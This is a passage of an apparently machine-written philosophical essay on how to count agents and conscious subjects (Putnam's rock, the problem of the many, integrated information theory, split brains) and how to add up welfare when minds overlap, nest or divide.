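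Recoding whole configurations defeats every test of this kind, whether or not it uses interventions. A lone blinker in the Game of Life alternates between two states of the grid. So does a grid with a thousand blinkers, all far apart. If we give each state of the grid an arbitrary number, both histories become the same sequence, 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. A test whose results stayed the same under all such recodings would have to count equally many individuals in both grids. Doubrovinski makes the general point that if arbitrary recodings are allowed, a history has no division into parts, so one can't tell two copies from one.

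This supports part of what Abel and colleagues claim. Besides bare states of the world and a law, a theory of individuals needs a specification of which parts of the world can vary separately, which Doubrovinski takes as given. But this relativity is much weaker than one in which every choice is arbitrary. Once the parts are given, names and labels make little difference, and in a world like ours, where influences travel through space, there are physical reasons to prefer some divisions to others.

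### Does a rock run every program?

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam used recodings of whole states to argue that every ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every *finite automaton* that has no inputs or outputs. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them.

A rock that lies in the sun for four minutes can be described as running the same program as a machine that alternates between two states, P and Q. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its surroundings keep changing it. We can therefore define "P" as any state the rock passes through in the first or third minute, and "Q" as any state it passes through in the second or fourth. The rock then goes through P, Q, P and Q, and physical causes lead from each to the next. Similar definitions work for any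 other sequence. If running the right program were enough for having a mind, the rock would have every mind that such a machine could have.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a machine's rule also covers situations that never arise. If a cloud had passed over, the rock would have been in a state that Putnam's translation doesn't cover. So the rock doesn't follow the rule, even though its actual history fits. Chalmers then showed that this reply isn't sufficient. An object could contain a clock that moves to a new state every second whatever happens, and a dial that stays at its setting. If each dial setting stands for a different starting state of the machine, and the clock counts the steps, the object does what the machine would do from every starting state, including those that never occur.

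Chalmers therefore requires more structure. He treats the machine's state as a list of component states, and each component must correspond to a separate part of the object. The parts must also affect one another as the rule requires, in every combination of their states. For a machine with 100 two-state components, there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ combinations. A rock is very unlikely to contain 100 parts that would behave correctly in all of them.

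This answer to Putnam is convincing. Like Doubrovinski's theorem, it excludes recodings of whole states by taking the separate parts as given. If the parts are regions of space, Chalmers's requirement also excludes the description by $a$ and $c$, because the value of $c$ depends on the region that contains $a$. But neither the answer nor the theorem helps derive the parts from the physics without assuming anything about which ones are separate.

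One could also answer Putnam by measuring the length of the translation. Putnam's translation between the states of a rock and the states of a program is a list that gains an entry every minute. The translation between the voltages in a real computer and the states of its program stays the same length however long the program runs. The rock's list has to specify every step of the computation itself, so a theory that favours short descriptions would reject it.

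### How the choice of language changes a prior

Appeals to short descriptions are also relative, because the length $K$ of the shortest program depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant $C$, the length of the longer of the two interpreters needed to run each language's programs in the other. But a difference of $C$ bits changes a weight of $2^{-K}$ by a factor of $2^C$, which is about $10^{30}$ for 100 bits.

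If evidence keeps coming in, it eventually outweighs any fixed factor that the choice of language adds to the prior odds. In Oesterheld's formula, though, a structure's size limits the evidence for its goal, and a glider's 22 cells can't raise the odds of a goal over indifference by more than a factor of $2^{22}$. Suppose that indifference takes 5 bits to describe and some goal takes 20. The goal starts with odds of 1 to $2^{15}$, and the evidence can make it at most 128 times as likely as indifference. In another language, indifference might still take 5 bits but the goal 45. Even the strongest evidence would then leave the goal about 260,000 times less likely than indifference. Whether this glider has the goal therefore depends on a choice of language that has nothing to do with gliders. For a structure with thousands of relevant cells, the evidence could be so strong that a difference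 of 25 bits wouldn't matter.

Choosing the simplest language doesn't solve the problem, because we have to describe languages in some language to compare them, and each is very simple when described in itself. Doubrovinski's thresholds also depend on the language, but changing it shifts them only by a constant, so verdicts that hold over a wide range of thresholds are unaffected. The same isn't true of Oesterheld's total, because the weights of all the meaningless scatters of cells come almost entirely from the prior, which depends on the language.

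## How many subjects there are when candidates overlap

A complete list of agents would not settle which of them are subjects of experience. Counting subjects is hard even in a healthy human brain, where nobody doubts that there is experience, because the brain contains a huge number of overlapping things that seem equally able to have experiences.

The philosopher Peter Unger introduced the puzzle in 1980 with the example of a cloud. A cloud has no sharp edge, so many collections of droplets, differing by only a few at the fringe, qualify equally well as the cloud. If all of them are clouds, there are millions where there seemed to be one. The same puzzle arises for anything whose boundary looks less clear from close up, including people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many*. In *The Mental Problems of the Many*, Unger later applied the puzzle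 to brains and considered whether there might be "many billions of experiencers" in a single desk chair.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and could support much the same experiences if it lost any one of them. For each neuron, the rest of the brain already exists as a part of the whole brain, whether or not a surgeon removes that neuron. That gives about 86 billion candidate subjects, and leaving out two neurons at a time gives about $3.7 \times 10^{21}$ more.

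Segal, in *Materialism and Mental Manyism*, sets out the reasoning in four steps:

1. If a person is a material thing, some collection of particles composes that person.
2. In that case, very many other collections, each differing by at most a few particles, also compose things.
3. These things are so similar to the person that they are conscious if the person is.
4. They are all distinct, so there are very many conscious beings where there seemed to be one.

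A candidate can also be much larger than the candidates it contains. Schwitzgebel argues in *The Weirdness of the World* that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) summarize the case in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*. The country, taken as a concrete thing with people as its parts, represents the world and itself, processes enormous amounts of information and responds intelligently to its surroundings. If that kind of organization is what makes a brain conscious, it is hard to say what the country lacks. If the argument works, every American is a subject and also part of a larger subject. Similar reasoning might apply to Luxembourg, Microsoft and the state of Delaware, and it is hard to say where to stop.

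### Only the largest candidate

One way to get back to a single subject is to deny that large parts of a conscious thing are conscious. Sider (2003), in *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, calls a property *maximal* if, roughly, large parts of a thing that has it don't have it. For example, all of a house except one window isn't a house, although it would be one if the window had never been there. In Sider's view, a conscious thing must have the right internal make-up and must not be a large part of something else with that make-up. All of a brain except one neuron meets only the first condition.

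The best argument for this view is that it fits how people talk. We say there is one house on the plot and one person in the chair. An interpretation of "conscious" that makes such statements true is more charitable than one that makes nearly all of them false.

Sider was replying to the philosopher Trenton Merricks, whose argument assumes that consciousness is *intrinsic*, meaning that it depends only on what a thing is like in itself. In *Maximality and Consciousness*, Merricks rejects the reply and denies that a person's being conscious depends on the external things they are attached to.

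Cutter's *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism* makes the objection that matters most for welfare. If someone is in agony, then all of their brain except one neuron is in a state that would be agony if that neuron weren't attached. We can decline to call that state agony, but agony is bad because of what it is like in itself, and attaching a neuron doesn't change that. Cutter calls the maximality answer "a wretched subterfuge", which is harsh, but the objection succeeds against anyone who wants to use the number of subjects in ethics. Houses don't raise the same problem, because nothing is good or bad for a house-like part of a house.

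Maximality may still leave more than one candidate. Suppose three atoms lie at the edge of a brain, and a thing with the right make-up can include any two of them but not all three. Then there are three largest candidates, none of which is part of another. The rule also doesn't cover nesting, because it applies only to large parts and a citizen is a tiny part of a country.

### Only the most integrated candidate

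The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory includes an *exclusion postulate*, which holds that among overlapping systems, only the one with the most *integrated information*, written $\Phi$, is conscious, whatever its size. Roughly, $\Phi$ measures how much the parts of a system constrain one another's past and future states. To calculate it, one divides the system in two, replaces the signals going one way between the halves with noise, and measures how much information is lost. $\Phi$ is the smallest loss that any such division produces.

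A simplified version that looks only at the next state shows how this can find a border. Suppose cells A and B swap states at every step. If noise replaces the signal from A to B, B's next state becomes a coin toss, which loses 1 bit. Cutting the signal from B to A also loses 1 bit, so the pair scores 1. If a third cell, C, copies A and affects nothing, cutting the signals from C to the other two loses nothing, so the three cells together score 0. The border therefore encloses A and B but not C.

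The border of a subject needn't match the border of an agent. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) evolved simulated creatures that catch or avoid falling blocks. Each has a network of up to eight nodes, with two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes. Juel and colleagues take the network as given and trace what causes its actions with a measure related to $\Phi$, but the wiring alone determines part of what $\Phi$ would be. Only the outside world sets the sensors, and the motors send nothing back to the other nodes. Any group that includes a sensor or a motor can therefore be cut without any loss, so its $\Phi$ is 0. If any part of the creature is a subject, it lies entirely among the hidden nodes, even though the whole creature catches the blocks.

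The score also depends on the *grain*, which is the size of the units and the length of the time step. A and B each return to their original states after two steps, so if we look only at every second step, they never appear to interact and the pair scores 0. The theory calculates $\Phi$ at every grain and uses the grain with the highest value, which here is the single step. This still requires a rule for which descriptions to compare. For example, we could describe the pair by the state of A and by whether A and B differ. Whether they differ never changes, so A has no effect on it, and the pair again scores 0.

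Exclusion is attractive because it gives a definite number of subjects. Its supporters also argue that experience is definite, since a person sees one whole scene and doesn't also see half of it separately. But this is evidence only about what that person's experience contains, not about whether part of the brain has a further experience unknown to the person. Cutter's objection applies here too, because a system ruled out as conscious only by a higher-scoring system that overlaps it may be intrinsically just like a conscious one.

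The theory also predicts abrupt changes in the number of subjects. Suppose that two brains each score 10, and that engineers gradually connect them. At first, the cut that least affects the combined system is across the new link, so the system's score is whatever the link contributes. When that score rises from 9.9 to 10.1, the number of subjects drops from two to one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, object that a tiny structural difference can change the number of subjects by any amount. If the $\Phi$ of the United States ever rose above that of its citizens, more than 300 million people would lose consciousness at once, perhaps while continuing their conversations.

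### Accepting all of them

*Manyists* accept that all the candidates are subjects and argue that this is harmless because the candidates share their experiences. Sutton, in *The Supervenience Solution to the Too-Many-Thinkers Problem*, compares thinking with weight. If a person weighs 150 pounds and one of their arms weighs 9, the scale shows 150, not 159, because the arm's matter is part of the body's matter. Similarly, a person and their brain both think, but they do it with the same neurons, so there is only one course of thought.

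The argument relies on *supervenience*. Thinking supervenes on brain activity if the thinking can't change unless the activity does. Supervenience therefore rules out the amount of thinking doubling when a brain becomes part of a larger body but its activity stays the same.

Sutton adds that people already ignore this kind of overlap when they count. A travel mug and the part of it that excludes the lid both hold the coffee, but we say that one thing is holding it.

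This shows that there needn't be too much thinking, but it doesn't show that the number of thinkers is irrelevant. The chair holds only 150 pounds of person, but a vast number of overlapping things that each weigh more than 100 pounds. Welfare could be like the total weight or like the number of heavy things. Sutton grants in a footnote that two objects don't share an instance of a property, because each instance depends partly on the object that has it. Francescotti takes the problem to be exactly that there are too many instances of mental properties, and finds Sutton's solution unconvincing. Sutton would count pains instead of the beings that share them, but leaves the question of which to count to ethicists, and that question is central to adding up welfare.

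Counting pains instead of subjects may not give a smaller number. Cutter points out that if a pain is a complicated event in a brain, then the same event minus the movement of one particle seems to be a pain too. *The problem of too many mental tokens reconsidered* (2024) argues that there are too many mental states, at least in cases where one person splits into two.

Manyists also have to explain what "I" refers to. Segal imagines that God announces a plan to destroy every particle that isn't part of one particular candidate, number 45. It seems that a person could sensibly hope to be number 45. But if all the candidates share one thought, and its "I" refers to all of them, there is nothing definite to hope for. Sutton holds that context determines what "I" refers to, so that "I didn't kick in the womb" is about an animal and "I would wake up in a different body" is about a person. This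 can work for a person and an animal, but no ordinary context distinguishes two brains that differ by one neuron. A manyist could reply that the hope is confused, since candidate 45 will go on having the same thoughts and experiences as before. This reply seems right to anyone who cares about their experiences continuing, but not to people who think there is a further fact about which candidate they are.

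### Using the result against materialism

Jonathan Simon (2017) calls the version about consciousness the "hard problem of the many", because the number of subjects seems to matter morally in a way that the number of clouds doesn't. Cutter and Segal discuss Simon's principle that, other things being equal, we should relieve the pain of more experiencers rather than fewer. If two people are in equal pain and we can help only one, the principle favours the larger person, who contains more candidates.

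If one person has 1,000 atoms that we could include or leave out, and another has 1,100, the second contains $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times as many candidates. Segal adds that a kidney donor would be risking millions of lives besides their own. Segal considers these results absurd and uses them to argue that people aren't material things.

Most philosophers hope to solve the puzzle about clouds and trees by appealing to vagueness. On one such account, we could make the word "tree" precise in many ways, and each way would pick out exactly one of the overlapping candidates. It is then definitely true that there is one tree, although no candidate is definitely the tree. Segal gives three reasons why this won't work for consciousness:

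- There is either something it is like to be a given thing or there isn't. Feeling woozy is not a borderline case, because it is a definite experience with a hazy character.
- The meaning of "conscious" doesn't rule out two overlapping conscious things, as the meaning of "tree" may rule out two overlapping trees.
- When someone thinks "I am conscious", the word "I" refers precisely to whoever is thinking it.

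Another approach treats the person, rather than the word "person", as vague. On this view there is one person, and some particles are neither definitely part of them nor definitely not. Segal replies that if the precise candidates also exist, it is indefinite whether each of them is the person, so none of them definitely lacks a property that the person definitely has, such as consciousness. Since consciousness has no borderline cases, all of them are conscious. If the precise candidates don't clearly exist, Segal argues that it still isn't definitely false that there are millions of subjects, which is nearly as bad.

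These arguments rely heavily on the claim that nothing is borderline conscious, which many materialists reject. They also draw a conclusion about what exists from a claim about what we ought to do. Cutter admits that this can look backwards, like concluding that recycling must help the environment because we ought to recycle, but defends it when the moral belief is basic enough. Simon's principle doesn't seem that basic, because its appeal comes from cases where the people are separate. Luke Roelofs, a manyist, replied in 2022 that the principle holds only if we count things that overlap almost completely as one. Segal finds it overwhelmingly plausible that we should count strictly, but offers no further argument.

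Giving up materialism doesn't guarantee the right number of subjects either. Cutter concedes that the laws connecting minds to brains could produce many immaterial subjects for each brain, and so proposes that dualists assume laws that produce only one. Cutter also describes a view on which people are wholly material but have irreducible mental properties, which the laws give only to the largest candidate. This view treats Sider's rule as a law of nature rather than a fact about a word.

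### A number that need not be whole

Schwitzgebel and Nelson accept what Segal's argument rules out. They define a subject as a bundle of experiences that are all *unified*, meaning they occur together, like the warmth of tea and the taste of cake for someone having both. By this definition, a billion overlapping brains that shared all their experiences would be one subject. They therefore face a different puzzle, about how experiences group together.

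Their main argument uses a case from Roelofs, in which two brains are slowly joined, one neural connection at a time, until they form a single mind. Unless the number of subjects is the same throughout, it must either jump at a particular connection or change without a sharp line. A jump would make a huge difference depend on a tiny one. Someone who insists on whole numbers must also accept such a jump in every possible way of joining any two minds. Even seemingly sudden changes, such as water freezing or a beam snapping, have intermediate stages when examined closely.

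A commenter on *Mind is uncountable*, a forum post that makes a similar argument, sees no reason why a small change in a brain shouldn't occasionally have a very large mental effect. That is a fair point about any one case, but Schwitzgebel and Nelson need only one possible case in which no small change has such an effect.

They also describe a computer that orbits a planet and controls 200 robots on the surface. If the computer does all the thinking and the robots only supply pictures and sound, there is one mind. If the computer and the robots all think for themselves and exchange brief messages, there are 201. In an intermediate case, a robot might form a plan of strength 3.4 to pick one flower while the computer sends a plan of strength 2.6 to pick another, and the stronger plan is carried out regardless of its source. We could describe this equally well as one mind making a decision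 or as two minds settling a disagreement.

In a variation, the robots do most of their thinking in a shared box. Each has 999,999 experiences that arise in the box and one of its own, such as a barely noticeable shape at the edge of its vision. A switch turns off the robots' individual experiences. If turning them off merges the minds, flipping the switch can change the number of minds from 200 to 1 and back while barely changing what the robots experience. If it doesn't, there are 200 minds with exactly the same experiences, produced by the same hardware.

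In a case called Tiny Overlap, two aliens have a million experiences each and share only one, the faint sound of a motor. In another, called Massive Overlap, they share a million experiences, but the experiences of a green dot and a red dot are each unified with everything except each other. The first case seems to contain two subjects, and the second seems to contain one slightly disunified subject. If the aliens' brains slowly fuse, turning the first case into the second, there should be a stage in between with neither clearly one subject nor clearly two.

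But a strict reading of the definition gives two subjects in both cases, because each contains two largest bundles of mutually unified experiences. In Massive Overlap, one bundle contains every experience except that of the red dot, and the other contains every experience except that of the green dot. Schwitzgebel and Nelson admit that this reading gives a whole number of subjects again, but they call it "wrongheaded" to treat each bundle as a subject when the system works almost exactly like a single one.

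The strict rule is worse than that example suggests. Suppose a mind contains 20 such pairs of dots, and everything in it is unified except the two members of each pair. A largest bundle then includes one dot from each pair, so the rule gives $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, subjects in a mind that is barely less unified than an ordinary one. Although the rule always gives a whole number, a count like this is useless. These cases show that we have no good rule for counting subjects, not that the world is indefinite, because every fact about which experiences go together is still definite.

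For the number of subjects to be indefinite in the world itself, two experiences would have to be neither fully together nor fully apart, a possibility that Schwitzgebel and Nelson also defend. People find this impossible to imagine. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that imagining two experiences side by side already unifies them, so our failure to imagine partial unity proves nothing. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that partial unity is possible. They also mention a more theoretical objection, that if unity is a fundamental feature of reality and nothing fundamental is vague, then unity can't be vague. Someone who thinks that unity arises from how information flows in a brain can reject the first assumption, as Schwitzgebel and Nelson believe Dennett would have.

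### What split brains show

Surgeons sometimes do something close to the reverse of Roelofs's case. To treat severe epilepsy, they cut the *corpus callosum*, a bundle of roughly 200 million nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Each half receives visual information from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, only the left half can speak.

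In experiments that began in the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues briefly showed split-brain patients a word or picture on the left. A patient would often report seeing nothing while the left hand picked out the matching object by touch, so the information guided the hand without reaching speech. The hemisphere that doesn't control speech can also match, choose and follow instructions, which strengthens the case for two subjects. Reacting to something without being able to report it isn't by itself evidence of two subjects, since ordinary people do that too. Schwitzgebel and Nelson cite the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter, who argues that these patients have two conscious minds in one body.

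Other findings point towards one subject. Outside the laboratory, the patients mostly behave like anyone else. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two patients could indicate, with either hand or in words, when something appeared anywhere in view, although they couldn't compare things on the left with things on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that perception was divided but consciousness wasn't. The results might also come from the remaining connections deeper in the brain, or from one half of the brain detecting movements that the other half causes.

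All the answers above can accommodate this behaviour. Sider can say that the whole brain is still the largest candidate, so there is still one subject. According to integrated information theory, there are two subjects once each half scores higher than the whole, and a single fibre could change the number. A manyist can say that both halves were subjects before the operation and that the surgeon only reduced what they share. Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest the right answer may be neither one nor two.

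When surgeons cut only part of the bundle and leave the rear intact, patients can usually still name what they see on the left, so abilities don't decline in proportion to the number of fibres cut. This threshold in what patients can do shows a threshold in the number of subjects only if that number changes along with patients' abilities.

The twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan are joined at the head and have connected brains. They have different personalities, and each can report some of what the other senses. Nearly everyone counts them as two people, but their reports don't show whether a taste they both notice is one experience with two subjects or two similar experiences.

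## How to add up welfare when individuals overlap, nest or divide

Whether Krista and Tatiana Hogan share one taste or have two similar ones matters to anyone who wants to add up how well everybody is doing. The usual sum is

$$W = \sum_{n \in N} w_n U_n,$$

where $N$ is a list of individuals, $U_n$ is the welfare of individual $n$ and $w_n$ is its weight. The weights are all equal if we follow Jeremy Bentham's principle that each should count for one. The formula doesn't determine who is on the list, but the list can determine the answer. Suppose a country has a million citizens with a welfare of 1 each, and also a collective mind with a welfare of −2 million. The total is 1 million if we list only the citizens and −1 million if we add the country, although nobody's life differs between the two calculations. Taking an average doesn't help, because we need to know how many individuals to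 divide by.

A fractional number of subjects would be easier to handle than an indeterminate one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson distinguish between a system being exactly 0.3589 of a subject and there being no fact about whether it is one subject or none. A fraction can be used to weight the system's welfare in the sum. But if a system is indeterminate between five subjects and seventeen, each with a welfare of 1, there may be no fact about whether it is better than ten separate subjects, each also with a welfare of 1.

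### Ways to draw up the list

Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, considers several ways to list the individuals whose welfare counts and finds a problem with each. Minds are fuzzy, because the events that make up a stream of consciousness happen at different places and times in the brain, with no sharp line between the agent and its surroundings. Minds may also be nested. In one thought experiment, the people of China telephone one another in a pattern that reproduces how a brain works. If such a pattern is all a mind needs, China has a collective mind, and its citizens are still conscious while they take part.

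Counting the citizens and then counting China too doesn't solve the whole problem. If one citizen's calls hardly matter, China without that citizen also seems to be a collective mind, and it isn't clear whether it deserves a weight of its own. Tomasik asks whether a new government department creates a conscious being and whether a corporate merger removes one. Tomasik calls such questions silly, but they arise as soon as we try to divide the world into separate minds. Tomasik's own view, that every subsystem of the universe is conscious to some degree, makes the problem worse.

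The usual approach is to choose the levels of organization that stand out, such as citizens and country, and then the most unified systems at each level. We weight each system by how sentient it seems and add up the results. The total depends on how many levels we notice and where we draw the boundaries between systems. Tomasik asks whether each chamber of the heart counts as well as the whole heart, and whether pairs of cells count as well as single cells.

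Counting only the smallest minds or only the largest would prevent nesting, but it would leave out other minds. Counting only China's citizens would omit a collective mind whose experiences differ from theirs, and counting only China would omit over a billion people. The smallest minds might also be neurons or atoms rather than people, and the largest might be the whole of reality.

We could instead count every subset of the universe. The observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms, and so about $2^{10^{80}}$ subsets. One of these consists of half of one person's brain and half the brain of someone on the other side of the planet. If we require each subset to be connected in space and time, we exclude that subset but keep a huge number of near-duplicates. For example, a person's body is one connected system, and the body plus a cubic centimetre of air in front of the forehead is another,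 though the air adds almost nothing to the experience. Tomasik thinks we should count such systems as one or give far less weight to those that include the extra air.

It seems more promising to start from kinds of experience. For each kind, such as a particular sort of fear, we describe the processing it requires as a template. We then search the universe for the smallest systems that match the template, which excludes a body plus extra air. Alternatively, we could count every system in proportion to how well it matches. Tomasik calls this approach "somewhat promising", but there might be as many templates as there are subsets of the universe. A short list would be manageable, but it might leave out many processes that matter morally.

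Ideally, we would calculate the value of a universe without dividing it into individuals. This is easy for a physical quantity such as total kinetic energy, which has no obvious ethical importance. Tomasik suspects that it may be impossible for welfare, because assessing it seems to require assessing the feelings and preferences of particular systems.

The same difficulty arises for other values. Someone who wanted as many paperclips as possible would have to decide whether a paperclip minus its ends counts as a second paperclip inside the first, and whether the clip plus the dust on it counts as a third. So maximizing some other quantity instead of welfare wouldn't avoid the problem unless we could define that quantity much more exactly than people define happiness or love.

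For now, Tomasik keeps the usual approach, hoping that it approximates whatever better method people eventually find. If animal-like agents are vastly more sentient than other systems, we can focus mostly on how our actions affect them. Tomasik would leave the harder puzzles to future generations, but worries that a very abstract theory might make us lose sight of how terrible ordinary animal suffering is. The usual approach is sensible when the options affect the same animals in different ways. It is much less helpful when the options differ in how many levels of organization exist, or in whether many small minds become one large one.

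### How often a sum over all structures counts one agent

Oesterheld's formula weights every structure by the goals that would explain it and counts all subsets. The following calculation, which neither Oesterheld nor Tomasik makes, shows how badly such a sum can overcount.

Suppose a world has ten cells, each ON or OFF, and three of them form an agent with the goal $u$. The other seven are irrelevant to the goal. A set containing the whole agent can include or exclude each of these seven, so there are $2^7 = 128$ such sets, counting the agent's three cells alone.

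Let $a$ be the state of the agent's cells and $b$ the state of $k$ background cells. A chooser who doesn't care about the background cells would set them at random, which gives each setting a probability of $2^{-k}$. If this is true for all the goals under consideration, the factor cancels in Bayes' theorem:

$$P(u \mid a,b) = \frac{P(a \mid u)\,2^{-k}\,P(u)}{\sum_{u'} P(a \mid u')\,2^{-k}\,P(u')} = P(u \mid a).$$

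Suppose $u$ has a prior of 0.1 and indifference 0.9. A chooser who wants $u$ picks the agent's three cells with probability 0.7, and an indifferent one picks them with probability 1/8. The posterior for the goal is then $0.07/0.1825 \approx 0.38$. Adding a background cell halves both likelihoods, so the posterior stays at 0.38. If the history fulfils the goal and so has value 1, the agent contributes about 49 to the total instead of 0.38, because all 128 sets inherit its goal.

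A five-cell agent in the same world lies inside only $2^5 = 32$ sets. If its goal has the same posterior, it counts for a quarter as much as the three-cell agent. Each extra background cell doubles both counts, so in a world of any size, an agent ten cells smaller than another counts 1,024 times as much. By contrast, when we count the overlapping candidates inside each person, the larger person counts for more. A large agent might make up some of the difference if its parts also carry evidence of its goal, but the two effects need not cancel.

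If all agents were the same size, the overcounting would matter little, because it would multiply everyone's welfare by roughly the same factor. The factor wouldn't be exactly the same, because a set that contains two agents with different goals splits its probability between them.

Counting only connected sets reduces the number of sets but introduces a new bias. If the ten cells form a row and the three-cell agent is at one end, eight unbroken runs of cells contain it. If the agent is in the middle, with three cells on one side and four on the other, $4 \times 5 = 20$ runs contain it. Its welfare would then count two and a half times as much in the middle of the row as at the end.

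Another repair is to divide the total by 1,024, the number of subsets of ten cells, so that it no longer grows with the background. But the three-cell agent then has a weight of 128/1,024, or 1/8, and the five-cell agent has a weight of 1/32, so the smaller one still counts four times as much. We could divide each agent's contribution by the number of sets that contain it, but that requires the list of agents that the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

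A weight that depends only on a set's size does not solve the problem. Let $w(n)$ be the weight of a set of $n$ cells, and require every possible agent to count exactly once. An agent that fills all ten cells lies in only one set, so $w(10) = 1$. A nine-cell agent lies in its own set and in the whole world, so $w(9) + w(10) = 1$ and $w(9) = 0$. The same reasoning makes all the smaller weights 0. The only such weighting therefore treats the whole world as a single structure and ignores everything else. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, total welfare can never exceed 1, however many agents the world contains, so a thousand people with fulfilled lives would count for hardly more than a few.

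Counting only minimal structures looks better, and resembles Tomasik's use of templates. A set would count only if no smaller set inside it supported the same goal equally well. The three-cell agent would then count once, and a country would still count separately if it had a goal that none of its citizens had. But this rule overcounts agents with spare parts. If any three of an agent's five cells are enough to support its goal, it contains ten minimal structures and counts ten times, while an agent with no spare cells counts once. This matters for brains, which have a great deal of redundancy. The rule also needs a standard for "equally well", since an extra cell might raise the posterior from 0.38 to 0.39.

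We could also limit how much the counted systems may overlap, then choose the largest collection that obeys the limit. For example, we might allow any two of a brain's left half, its right half and the whole, but not all three. The number of subjects would then probably grow at most in proportion to the number of neurons, which is far better than doubling with each added neuron. However, someone has to choose the limit, and if the whole is happy and both halves are miserable, the total depends on which two we keep.

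Oesterheld's sum over time steps adds another bias. If a person who lives for 80 years and another who lives for 40 both want a forest to survive, the longer-lived person's preference counts about twice as much. Oesterheld's utility functions evaluate the whole history, so the sum counts the forest's survival again at every step at which somebody who wants it exists. Summing over time would be natural for pleasure, which happens at particular times and adds up the longer it lasts. Averaging over each person's lifetime would avoid this bias, but it would require knowing which structures at different times are the same person.

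### One pain with two subjects

Even if we had a complete list of subjects, we would still have to decide how to count an experience that two of them share. *Subject counting* adds its value to the total once for each subject that has it, while *state counting* adds it only once. The two methods give the same total if every experience belongs to only one subject.

Suppose you and a friend both feel the sensations of a single hand, through a region that connects equally to both of your brains, and you share nothing else. Someone hits the hand with a hammer. There is only one painful sensation, but two people are in severe pain, which seems about as bad as hitting two separate people. If severe pain has a badness of 10 and moderate pain 6, state counting gives a total of 10, because it counts the shared sensation once. Under state counting, scarce pain relief should therefore go to two unconnected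 people in moderate pain, whose total is 12, rather than to you and your friend.

Subject counting gives the better answer here, but it does badly when subjects share nearly everything. If manyists are right, subject counting implies that a hammer blow to a larger person's hand is enormously worse than one to a smaller person's, because the larger person contains far more overlapping subjects. State counting implies that the two blows are about equally bad.

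The Hogan twins suggest a way to reconcile these verdicts. Krista likes ketchup, but Tatiana doesn't and has tried to scrape it off her own tongue when she wasn't eating any. If they share a single taste experience, that taste is part of a pleasant experience for Krista and an unpleasant one for Tatiana. There would then be little reason to call the taste good or bad in itself.

Some defenders of state counting generalize from this case. They argue that an experience is good or bad largely because of its place in a whole mind, a view they call *holism*. In a strong version, the sensation from the injured hand isn't bad in itself, but it makes your experience as a whole unpleasant, and your friend's too. Those two whole experiences are separate states, so state counting counts both. In a weaker version, the sensation is somewhat bad in itself and also causes fear, bad memories and frustrated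 plans in each of you. If 2 of the 10 units of badness belong to the shared sensation and the other 8 arise separately in each mind, the total is $2 + 8 + 8 = 18$, close to the 20 that subject counting gives. For subjects who share all their experiences, the fear and frustration are shared as well, and the total stays at 10.

If holism is true, and a collective mind's welfare depends on the overall structure of its experience, the collective might be pleased even though each of the million small minds nested within it is displeased. So we couldn't work out the welfare of a conscious country just by asking its citizens how they feel. Such a mismatch is less likely when two large parts make up most of the collective mind.

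Opponents of state counting object that pains are bad because they are bad for the beings who feel them, so it is a kind of fetishism to count the pains instead of the beings. Holists can answer that, in their theory, a pain's badness comes mostly from its effect on somebody's whole experience. Two subjects who share all their feelings, intentions and values also share everything that makes them matter as individuals, so the fetishism might instead lie in counting them separately because they differ by one cell.

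That is a good answer for complete overlap, but strong holism has trouble when the overlap is nearly complete. The two candidate subjects in the Massive Overlap case differ only by a coloured dot. Their whole experiences are still different states, so if only whole experiences are good or bad, state counting seems to count both. Strong holism therefore risks counting twice in the very cases where state counting was supposed to help. Weak holism avoids this if most of the badness belongs to parts that the two subjects share, but it then treats the shared hand less like two separate injuries. A holist therefore needs some way to measure how much two whole experiences have in common.

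Holism also depends on facts about the brain. People enjoy horror films and hard climbs, which suggests that context can turn an unpleasant feeling into part of a pleasant experience. But the unpleasant part may still be bad and be outweighed. If neuroscientists found a system that produces unpleasantness regardless of what else is happening in the mind, two people might share that unpleasantness, and the solution would fail. Finding such a system for the sensation of pain would not be enough, because people can mind the same sensation more or less. Split-brain patients are hard to evaluate even if holism is true, because if they have two subjects, these share much of their agency and their view of themselves, as well as a few sensations.

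Another approach is to measure how much experience there is. *Experience size* distinguishes the claim that welfare depends only on how intensely good or bad an experience feels from the claim that welfare is proportional to intensity, other things being equal. The second claim allows the size of the experience to matter too. Suppose that surgery splits a patient's mind into two streams, each with almost the same intensity of feeling as before, and the patient is then put in an ice bath. If only intensity matters, the bath might be 1.98 times as bad as it would have been before the surgery. If each stream is also about half as large, it might be 0.99 times as bad. Measuring size makes the exact number of subjects less important, but it requires a unit of size that works for different minds.

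### People who will divide

Two people have equally painful migraines, and there is only one painkiller left. Next week, surgeons will transplant the two halves of one of these patients' brains into separate bodies, and both resulting people will remember that patient's life. Most people would see no reason to favour that patient today, but one popular account of personal identity seems to imply that there is one.

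The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1976 that a person is a series of momentary *stages*, linked by whatever relation matters for survival, such as memory and continuity of character. The series must be as long as it can be while all its stages are linked to one another. The two people who wake up after the operation aren't linked to each other, but both are linked to all the earlier stages. So there are two series with a common beginning, and two people have been present all along. This view avoids saying that one person becomes identical to two people, but it implies that two people have that migraine.

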